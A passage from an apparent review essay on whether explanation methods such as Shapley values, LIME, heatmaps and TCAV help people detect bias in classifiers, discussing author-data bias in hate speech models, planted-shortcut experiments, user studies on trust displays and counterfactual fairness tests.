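This experiment kept one tweet fixed and replaced the data about its author with data from three randomly chosen users: one who had posted other racist tweets, one who had posted sexist tweets and one who had posted no hateful tweets. The classifier gave the tweet a 64% probability of being racist with the data from the user with racist tweets, 12% with the data from the user with sexist tweets and 19% with the data from the user with no hateful tweets. According to the Shapley values, the tweet's words contributed about as much each time, and only the data from the user with racist tweets pushed the score towards racism.

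It isn't entirely clear which tweet they used. The text refers to "the same tweet" right after discussing the anti-Black one, but the plot captions name the anti-Muslim one, and the plots list the words "muslims" and "god". The plots are probably right, which makes the result more serious, because the text model had flagged the anti-Muslim tweet with 75% confidence. Adding the data of an author with a clean record would then have made the classifier miss racism it could detect from the words alone. If the tweet was the anti-Black one, the text model would have missed it anyway.

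The fall from 64% to 19% shows that the author's identity can determine the classification, but the exact figures depend on three randomly chosen people. Waseem and Hovy count only nine users who wrote racist tweets in the collection, and the one picked may have written nearly all of those tweets. With a different author who had a clean record, the probability might have been 5% or 45%. Running the tweet with the data of each of the 2,024 authors would have shown how much the probability varies within each group.

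The swapped inputs may also have been unlike anything in the training data. The researchers built each vocabulary from all of an author's tweets, so the words of a real tweet always appear in its author's vocabulary. An invented tweet paired with a stranger's vocabulary breaks this pattern unless someone adds the new words to the vocabulary, and Mosca and colleagues don't mention doing so. A neural network can behave erratically on combinations that were absent from its training data, so the mismatch could explain part of the drop.

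The social model had to depend on the author's data to some extent, because data that never changed its classifications could not have improved its F1 score. The gain in accuracy and what Mosca and colleagues call a "new type of bias" therefore both come from this dependence. The swap is useful mainly because it shows how large the dependence can be.

### Whether the author's data caused the gain

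Mosca and colleagues saw that data about a tweet's author could have large Shapley values and concluded that these data were the reason for the higher scores. This doesn't follow, because a Shapley value measures how a feature moves the classifier's output, and its calculation doesn't use the correct label. If the author's history changed the classification of 100 tweets, correcting 50 mistakes and introducing 50 new ones, the history could have a large Shapley value for all 100 while accuracy stayed the same.

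Something similar happened in a later study, which Wich carried out in 2021 with Mosca and three others and included in his dissertation, *Addressing Weak Points of Abusive Language Detection on Social Media* (2022). On the Davidson data, the author's history accounted for 21% of the total attribution in the full model. Yet adding the history to a text-only model lowered the average F1 score from 76.1 to 75.5, and adding it to a model with text and network data raised it from 76.2 to 76.5. Differences this small could be chance, so the history influenced the outputs considerably but had no clear effect on the F1 score.

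The difference in F1 between the text model and the social model is better evidence that context helped. However, the social model also has an extra layer and many more weights. Mosca and colleagues say they can rule out the architecture as the cause, but the experiment they report for this is the Shapley analysis. A direct check would be to retrain the social model with the user data shuffled among the tweets, which would keep the architecture but remove the information about who wrote each tweet.

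### Familiar and unfamiliar authors

Even if the author's data caused the gain, the gain might not carry over to new authors. Mosca and colleagues split the tweets at random, so the same author could appear in both the training and test sets. A prolific author's vocabulary is almost enough to identify them, so the social model could learn which authors go with which label. The vocabularies also included words from the test tweets. This leaked no labels, but a real moderation system would not have access to the words of tweets that an author has yet to write.

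Arango and colleagues showed that text-only classifiers can perform much worse on tweets by unfamiliar authors. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, one of the two classifiers they tested found 15.4% of the hateful tweets and the other found 3.5%, which gave F1 scores of 23.5 and 6.7 for the hateful class. They also tried to repair the collection by keeping at most 250 tweets per user and class and adding hateful tweets from the Davidson data. On a third collection, the classifiers' F1 scores for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, although the new training set was less than half the size. Precision, however, fell from 69.1% to 44.8% for one classifier and from 59.5% to 48.4% for the other. The new training set contained a larger share of hateful tweets, which probably made both classifiers more likely to flag tweets as hateful.

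Waseem and Hovy had tested author information that could also apply to people outside the collection. Adding the author's gender to a classifier that used short sequences of letters raised its F1 score from 73.89 to 73.93, and adding location as well lowered it to 73.62. These results are consistent with the suspicion that author data help mainly by identifying individuals. But Waseem and Hovy could infer a gender for only about half of the users, so the test was weak.

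The results for racism don't fit the suspicion well. Recognising a single author would have been enough to catch nearly all the racist tweets, yet the social model's F1 score for racism rose only from 0.711 to 0.735. It gained far more on sexism, which had hundreds of authors, although one of them wrote 44% of the sexist tweets. The model evidently didn't make full use of the information that identified the main author of racist tweets, and the published results don't show why.

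Wich put all of each author's tweets in either the training data or the test data, and he describes any overlap in authors as data leakage. The classifier processed the text with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. For the history, it received a list of which of 500 common terms the author had used. A separate network condensed the author's position among the other users into 32 numbers. The table compares the results with those of Mosca and colleagues, using the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels. For Mosca and colleagues, this average differs from the overall score they report.

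| Collection | Authors in training and test | Text only | With author data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem (Mosca and colleagues) | Shared | 76.5 | 82.5 | 6.0 |
| Waseem (Wich) | Separate | 80.3 | 82.7 | 2.4 |
| Davidson (Mosca and colleagues) | Shared | 63.4 | 70.0 | 6.6 |
| Davidson (Wich) | Separate | 76.1 | 76.5 | 0.4 |

The studies differ in more than whether they separate authors. DistilBERT extracts much more from the text than a word list does, which leaves less for the author's data to add, and Wich could recover only 14,939 of the Davidson tweets. Chaudhry and Lease made a cleaner comparison by keeping the classifier the same, and the gain still shrank sharply. In both comparisons, author data still helps with unfamiliar authors, but much less than a random division suggests.

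On the Waseem data, the history alone raised the score by 2.4 points. The network alone raised it by 0.1, as it did in the Davidson data and in a third, German collection. These results don't support Wich's explanation that the larger gain on the Waseem data came from their denser follower network.

Putting different authors in the training and test sets also cannot make up for having too few of them. The history accounted for 35% of the attribution on the Waseem test data, and Wich traces this to four users who wrote nearly all the abusive tweets. One user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, so the set without that user has fewer than a hundred of them. The results may therefore depend heavily on which set a few people are in, and this may be one reason why Wich's text-only score of 80.3 is so far above the averages of 44 and 35 that Arango and colleagues found with separated authors.

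### The same dependence as a benefit

Wich's explanations are more detailed than those of Mosca and colleagues because they divide the influence of the history among individual words and the influence of the network among communities of users. They also show how many "haters" each community contains. A moderator could see from such a chart that a classification depends partly on whom the author is connected to.

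Wich illustrates this with a tweet from the Davidson data labelled "hate", which taunts someone for being white and calls them or a relative a pig. Based on the text alone, the classifier leaned very slightly towards "not hateful", but the author's past words and connections changed the verdict to "hateful". Wich presents this as an excellent example of how additional data can help. But the calculation is the same kind as in the author swap, and the classifier might have passed the same words from somebody else. The author's influence looks like a benefit here because the verdict matched the human label, but that label cannot show whether an author's past is fair evidence about a new tweet.

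Wich and his co-authors also argue that their model is less vulnerable to bias than comparable models because it comes with explanations. But Shapley values don't change the model's decisions, so they can reduce bias only if someone acts on them.

### Conversations and speakers in newer systems

Recent studies often look for context in the surrounding conversation instead of the author's past. In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) classified Twitter replies using information about the tweet being answered. Features of that tweet's content improved the results considerably, but features of the account that posted it did not. That account belongs to the possible target of abuse, so this result provides little evidence about the value of information about the abuser. The labels are also a limitation, because they came from Perspective, a Google program that scores the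 text of comments. A classifier trained to reproduce those scores has little to gain from account information, even if human judges would consider it.

A classifier may need only a small part of the conversation to detect hate speech. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) represents a discussion as a network of comments. Each extra layer of the classifier brings in comments one reply further away. The classifier achieved its best F1 score, 0.762, with three layers, when it typically saw five comments, but the differences between two and five layers were not statistically significant.

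Moderators can give a language model context by adding it to the instructions. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that two sentences of context helped models detect hundreds of toxic comments they had missed without it, but also caused new errors. Under a video of a football match, someone joked that a player deserved the status of a war veteran for a foul that stopped a Serbian counter-attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both flagged this harmless remark once they were given the context. Context about the subject of a conversation can therefore mislead a classifier even when it includes no information about the author.

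People judge some posts partly by who wrote them. Members of a community may use a slur among themselves with pride or affection, a practice called reclamation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines how members of the affected communities judge such posts. For two of the three slurs studied, whether they flagged a post depended strongly on who they assumed had written it. For the third, the n-word, they gave more weight to whether the use seemed derogatory. A text-only classifier can reproduce judgments that depend on the writer only by guessing who the writer is from the words.

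In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts from that project. None agreed reliably with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators answered as if each post's author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt gave the models a definition of the task but no surrounding context.

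Chance and Chang also tried adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. An auditor who read only the new reasons could easily conclude that the models had become more sensitive to context. A language model's written justification is a kind of explanation, but it is poor evidence of what a decision depends on if it can change while the decision stays the same.

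### A measure of contextual bias

Dalla Vecchia and Stefanidis (2025), in *Bias Evaluation in Contextual Machine Learning*, propose a number for the bias that a contextual feature introduces. They compare a classifier that has the feature with one that lacks it, and record the difference in precision for each class:

Δₜ = precisionₜ(with the feature) − precisionₜ(without it).

The *contextual bias* of feature *c* is the standard deviation of these differences over the *K* classes:

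CB(*c*) = √[ (1/*K*) × Σₜ (Δₜ − Δ̄)² ],

where Δ̄ is their average. Suppose that adding an author's history changes precision by +0.10 for racism, 0 for sexism and −0.04 for neither. The average is 0.02, and the three differences deviate from it by 0.08, −0.02 and −0.06. The squares of these deviations average about 0.0035, and the square root gives a contextual bias of about 0.059.

Removing each feature in turn and training a new classifier each time takes a lot of computation, so Dalla Vecchia and Stefanidis plan to use *machine unlearning*, which removes information from a trained model by rebuilding only the affected parts. Their example classifier predicts how crowded Verona's sights will be, using contextual features such as the weather and public holidays. It is less precise for medium crowds (0.73) than for small (0.82) or large ones (0.86), but they have not yet reported the contextual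 bias of any feature, so it is unknown whether context causes the gap.

The measure compares classes of decisions rather than groups of people. If a moderation classifier relied on authors' religion and this raised precision by 0.05 for every label, the contextual bias would be zero, no matter how unfair the practice was. Like occlusion, the measure can also miss a feature that has a substitute, such as an author's followers when the vocabulary also identifies the author.

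A high value can also be misleading. Dalla Vecchia and Stefanidis allow other scores in place of precision, so the measure can be applied to the F1 scores of Mosca and colleagues, with all the author's data treated as one feature. The differences for the Waseem data are 0.024, 0.129 and 0.026, which give a contextual bias of 0.049. For the Davidson data they are 0.193, 0 and 0.006, which give 0.090. The Davidson value is nearly twice as high because the author's data mostly helped with "hate", the label the text model handled worst. Here a high contextual bias means context made the classifier's performance more even across the labels. An auditor can use the measure to find a feature worth examining, but needs the individual differences to interpret the result.

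### From one model to explanations in general

Mosca and colleagues found a tweet that their social model classified differently depending on who wrote it. A single well-documented example like this is enough to prove that the model's output depends on the author, however many other tweets it classifies correctly. On a platform that has promised to judge posts by their words alone, that dependence is a learned bias.

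The example doesn't show how often explanations would reveal such a bias. Mosca and colleagues had added the author's data themselves and gave each kind its own bar in the chart, so they knew where to look. They would not have had this advantage with a text-only classifier that recognises authors by their wording. The clearest evidence came from swapping the author, and the Shapley values mainly helped to locate the cause. Estimating a detection rate would require many classifiers, some with a known bias and some without, and a count of how often people using the explanations miss a real bias or report one that isn't there.

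## Experiments with planted bias: do methods and people find it?

Researchers can make a classifier with a known bias by planting a shortcut, which means altering the training data so that an irrelevant feature predicts the label. After training the classifier, they check that it relies on the planted feature, since it may ignore the shortcut. To test whether an explanation reveals this reliance, they can compare it with the one a perfect method would give, or show it to people and ask what they conclude. They can also test the method on a second classifier trained on unaltered data. If the method reports the shortcut in both, it doesn't distinguish the classifier that relies on the shortcut from the one that doesn't.

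*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple way to check whether a classifier relies on a planted feature. The training set contains pictures of dogs, ships and cars, and some of the dog pictures have a coloured square in the lower right corner. After training, the researchers paste the same square onto pictures of ships. If the classifier now labels the ships as dogs, it has learned to rely on the square. The researchers repeat this with 17 proportions of marked dog pictures, from 0% to 100%, to see how common the square must be before the classifier relies on it.

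### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known experiment of this kind is in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos, which they had chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

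The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's decisions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged which answers mentioned snow or the background.

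| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result is weaker than its fame suggests. Snow is easy to see and fills a large part of a picture, so LIME can highlight it and anyone can recognise it. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any explanations. There was no control group, so we can't rule out that some students noticed the snow, or suspected that something was wrong, just because they looked at the same photos and answered the same questions twice. Nobody saw explanations of a sound classifier, so we also don't know whether the students would have lost trust in that one too.

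*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a much larger study, with 1,150 online participants, that used similar husky and wolf photos and added the missing control. Participants had to learn to predict a classifier's decisions, and one group received explanations with no useful information. This group did worse than people who received no explanations, so real explanations can't help just because any explanation makes people pay more attention.

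Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people on a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their newsgroup classifier, which relied on message headers and the names of frequent posters, scored 94.0% on its own test data but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites about religion. They made a second version by removing many of the misleading words from the training data, and it scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the websites. Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared explanations from the two versions for six messages. They were good at picking the version that did better on the websites, although the other version had the higher test score. In another experiment, workers without training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion.

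The shortcut was easy for these workers to recognise, since it takes no expertise to see that "Posting" has little to do with atheism. Those who compared the two versions also knew that they had to choose one, whereas an auditor usually has a single classifier and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* around a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the images, and the engineer has no reason to suspect that it does.

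The researchers used three collections of images: hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. In each, they planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-ray collection, for example, the signal marked X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

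To measure reliance, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the signal that a classifier had put in some other class, and added the signal. The reliance score is the share that then moved to the marked class:

reliance = P(marked class with the signal | another class without it).

They called a classifier "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

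They tested four attribution methods. Two were gradients and integrated gradients. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients over 50 copies of the image with random noise added, and *guided backpropagation* computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. To compare heatmaps, the researchers used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and well below 0.1 for random ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their measures cover three situations:

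- **Known shortcut:** the spurious classifier's heatmap for an image with the signal, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the heatmaps of the spurious and the normal classifier for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm:** the heatmaps of both classifiers for an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal classifier then appears to use a signal that it ignores. A variant compares the normal classifier's heatmap with the ideal one.

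The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
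| Blur: unknown shortcut | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

If an engineer already suspects the tag and picks an image that contains it, the heatmaps highlight it fairly well, but they also highlight it for a classifier that ignores it. This was clearest in the dog photos. With plain gradients, the normal classifier's heatmap was closer to the ideal one (0.76) than the spurious classifier's was (0.71), so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the classifier relied on it. Some of this similarity may be an artefact of the index, which compares whole images. The ideal heatmap for a small tag is almost blank, and two mostly blank images score as similar even if they differ at the tag.

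Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal the tag to someone who only looks at images without it. Their numbers are less clear, since values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two classifiers' heatmaps differed quite a lot, except with guided backpropagation. But the heatmaps of two normal classifiers might differ just as much, and an engineer rarely has a normal classifier for comparison. Even if a heatmap looked odd, it could not point to a tag that isn't in the image.

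The blur was harder to detect. Even for images that contained it, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal one was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three collections. The size of this failure is uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears from its label to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. But a heatmap can at best highlight the background, so the engineer would still have to guess that the blur mattered.

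Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with the planted signals and with six anatomical concepts that radiologists use to judge the age of a hand. When they tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the dependence, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, they couldn't detect a difference between the spurious and the normal classifier. They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so that nobody has to think of the concepts in advance. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

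The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a decision, that is, by how much training the classifier without each one would change the error on the test image. If the test image has a tag and the classifier relies on tags, tagged images rise to the top of the list. Again, this helps only someone who thinks to test a tagged image. The ranking can also be falsely reassuring, because a common measure of its quality is how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image. This measure improved when the classifier relied on the planted signal, since all the marked training images came from one class.

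### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter knew nothing about machine learning. One of two randomly assigned groups learned in advance that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

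| Material shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led people without a warning to reject the spurious classifier. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

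The explanations did lower the ratings that participants gave the spurious classifier when they had not been warned. The median was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, and the paper marks these ratings as statistically significant. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still gave the normal classifier a median of 4, so they may have sensed that something was wrong with the spurious one. But 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop anyone from using a classifier. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both classifiers equally, which suggests that they made participants more doubtful in general and did not help them detect the problem.

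### Coughs and other sounds

Several newer experiments use audio, where a shortcut can occupy a known stretch of time. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a collection of speech in four emotions. They measured performance with the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943 with the coughs, which is strong evidence that the classifier had learned to use them.

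The researchers explained decisions with a variant of LIME that silences tenth-of-a-second segments and fits a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) instead of a weighted sum. Its estimates of segment importance located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a segment with a cough had a 92% chance of ranking above a segment without one.

Bolaños and colleagues believe that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. This is plausible, since a cough in every happy recording would be hard to overlook, but they didn't test it on anyone. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on the original recordings gave the most weight to the word "great" but also gave some to an added cough. A highlighted cough therefore doesn't prove that the classifier learned a shortcut.

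Instead of planting shortcuts, many studies judge an explanation by how far the classifier's score falls when the explanation's highest-ranked segments are removed. The researchers could also check this test, because they knew where the relevant sounds were. In a task that involved counting drum hits, SHAP did best on the test but worst at locating the hits, so an auditor who relied on the test could easily choose the wrong method.

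In a follow-up, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each of five target sounds, they trained a classifier on clips in which the target always occurred with a particular second sound. They then tested each classifier with and without the second sound. A clear fall in recall, here averaged over the target and all other sounds, meant that the classifier had learned the shortcut.

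| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Related description found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

Four of the five classifiers, all but the one for dogs, had learned the shortcut. The researchers tried to find the shortcuts without naming them in advance. They kept only the most important tenth of each clip and had six audio-language models describe what was left. Another language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few recurring concepts, and a concept counted only if at least three of the six models supported it. This procedure clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, wind,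 only vaguely. It did not report the second sounds for classifiers trained without them, or the clock for the dog classifier.

This is more encouraging than the results of Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody had to tell the system what to look for. But the test was small, and the lists contained some strange entries. The describing models produced "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for the yelps of a small dog. The researchers could dismiss these because they knew what they had planted, but an auditor would have to investigate each one.

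### When the display changes the verdict

An auditor may also miss a bias that the explanation shows correctly. Three recent studies examine how people respond to different presentations of information about a biased model. The first, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), had 818 participants, most of them not experts. They judged a model that decided on loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven decisions with explanations, including those for a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received different decisions.

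The researchers first compared six common displays. Two of them, SHAP's "waterfall" and "force" plots, show the same numbers in different arrangements. With the waterfall plot, average perceived bias was 12.6 and average trust was 52.0; with the force plot, they were 15.0 and 45.8. Across all six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). This makes sense because the model was unfair, and a statistical analysis suggested that greater awareness of the bias accounted for nearly all of the relationship.

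Three controlled experiments followed. Each compared two versions of a display or model, with about 75 people per version. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small, and those around 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| State each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
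| Replace the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a more complicated display for the same unfair model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the last two rows, making the display more complicated lowered perceived bias almost as much as making the model fairer did. This is worrying because a company could make its model seem less biased just by adding charts.

These effects are less certain than the reported significance levels (mostly *p* < 0.001) suggest. With 75 people per version, a difference of 0.22 could easily arise by chance, and the tests probably counted several answers from each person as if from different people. The bias was also easy to suspect because sex appeared in the list of features. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory for that reason. People's own prospects seemed to affect trust more than any display did. Trust was much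 higher (*d* = 1.26) when participants expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one.

### Reassuring but uninformative detail

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built an extremely biased model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right more often, 94.8% of the time.

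"Trust junk" is material in an explanation that makes a model seem trustworthy without helping anyone assess it. Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether they would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but some was misleading. For instance, the similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model would have failed every Black man.

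Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 for those who saw the least. Judging by the published test statistics, group differences account for about 14% of the variation in agreement and 11% in trust, which is substantial for a change of display.

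The evidence about perceived fairness is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group with the least information rated the model 3.9 for fairness between races, and the other two groups rated it 4.8, a statistically significant difference. The ratings for gender, general bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its decisions.

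No group saw an explanation that would have revealed the rule, such as a chart with large bars for race and gender and none for the other features. The study therefore doesn't show that people overlook bias in a faithful explanation. It found that a detailed display can raise trust even when it omits the rule's use of race and gender. An auditor who relies on a company's own dashboard could be misled in the same way.

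### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant offenders parole. They adapted real records so that criminal histories and reoffending rates were the same for Black and white offenders and for men and women. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice from a supposed AI system, and 32 with advice and a chart showing how biased the system was towards an ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

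The experiment used no real AI system. The advice was correct half the time by design, and a random number generator produced the charts. The experiment therefore tests how people react to a display about bias, and cannot show whether an explanation detects real bias.

The researchers measured fairness by the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for one group of offenders and for the other. The average gap between Black and white offenders fell from 26.6 percentage points to 11.1, a drop of about 0.9 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the fairness explanations made decisions significantly fairer than decisions people made alone.

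But the gaps would probably have shrunk anyway, because the number of decisions grew. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four Black and four white offenders. If they get three right in one group and two in the other, the gap is 25 points. Such chance gaps tend to shrink with more decisions. The last row of the table shows the average gap for an imaginary participant who has no bias and is right 60% of the time, which was roughly the accuracy in all three conditions.

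| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With advice (16) | With advice and charts (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white offenders | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Male and female offenders | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Unbiased participant, by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not evidence that participants were biased in the first place or that the charts made them fairer. The gap between men and women shrank just as much, although the charts were only about ethnicity. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

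Other results are less affected by this problem. Even after watching an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias in the charts 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the version with charts 65 out of 100 for usability, compared with 73 for advice alone and 76 for no advice. If people misread a third of the charts that show bias directly, they will probably make more mistakes when they have to infer it from attributions.

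### How planted shortcuts differ from real biases

A planted shortcut is usually easier to find than a real bias. The tag in the hand X-rays marked a single class, always looked the same and changed more than 85% of the decisions tested. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in language models shifted approval rates by only about 4 percentage points. An author's history is also spread over many words and may be partly relevant to the task, whereas a hospital tag doesn't show how old a child is. A method that finds planted tags may therefore still miss real biases, and a method that misses the tags is unlikely to find subtler biases.

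In another respect, the experiments may be too pessimistic. People who audit a moderation or loan classifier already know to check for religion, ethnicity and sex. They are more like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned, although that warning helped only when combined with TCAV. The results for unwarned participants apply more to unexpected shortcuts, such as the padding around aeroplane photos.

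*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts that nobody planted. A language model looks through training examples and proposes suspicious patterns, each written as a small program that tests whether a text contains the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a classifier trained on that data may not use the word. To test whether classifiers relied on the patterns, they had a language model edit each pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's output changed. This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and that RoBERTa, a related classifier, relied on six. For classifiers that judge whether reviews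 are positive, they found patterns in the data but no evidence that the classifiers used them.

The patterns included two well-known biases, a reliance on negation and a reliance on words that both sentences share. Finding them again is a good sign, although the language model's training data may have described them. There is also no complete list of a classifier's biases on real data, so Ravuru and Srivastava can count the patterns they confirmed but not the ones they missed.

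## Experiments that change one attribute and compare the decisions

Researchers can also check a classifier for one bias at a time without planting a shortcut. In a *counterfactual test*, they change one attribute of an input, hold the rest fixed and record whether the decision changes. Mosca and colleagues did this by keeping a tweet and replacing the data about its author. Such a test can also check an explanation. If an attribution method ranks the word "Muslim" high in a decision, replacing that word should noticeably change the classifier's score.

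### Individual unfairness

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used this idea to compare explanation methods for hate speech classifiers. They first needed a number for the effect of a swap. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.80, and the score falls to 0.60 when someone replaces "Black" with "white". The *individual unfairness* of the prediction is the difference, 0.20. For a comment *x* that mentions group *g*, the general formula is

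IU(*x*) = | *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x* with *g*′ in place of *g*) |,

where *f* is the probability of the category that the classifier chose for the original comment, and the average runs over the other groups *g*′. The decision itself need not change. With a threshold of 0.5, the comment in the example counts as toxic both times.

Averaging the scores of the replacements can hide an effect when there are more than two groups. Wang and colleagues compared Christians, Muslims and Jews. Suppose a comment about Christians scored 0.60, and the same comment scored 0.80 about Muslims and 0.40 about Jews. The two replacements would average 0.60, so the original's individual unfairness would be zero even though the score depends on religion.

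Low individual unfairness also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. On comments that mention race, the scores of BERT, a pretrained language model that the researchers had fine-tuned as a classifier, shifted by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped reduced this to 0.5 points. But the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed then differed by 18.5 points between the two racial groups, up from 10.0. Comments about different groups differ in more than the identity words, so the results of a counterfactual test and a group outcome test can move in opposite directions.

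### Whether attributions agree with the swaps

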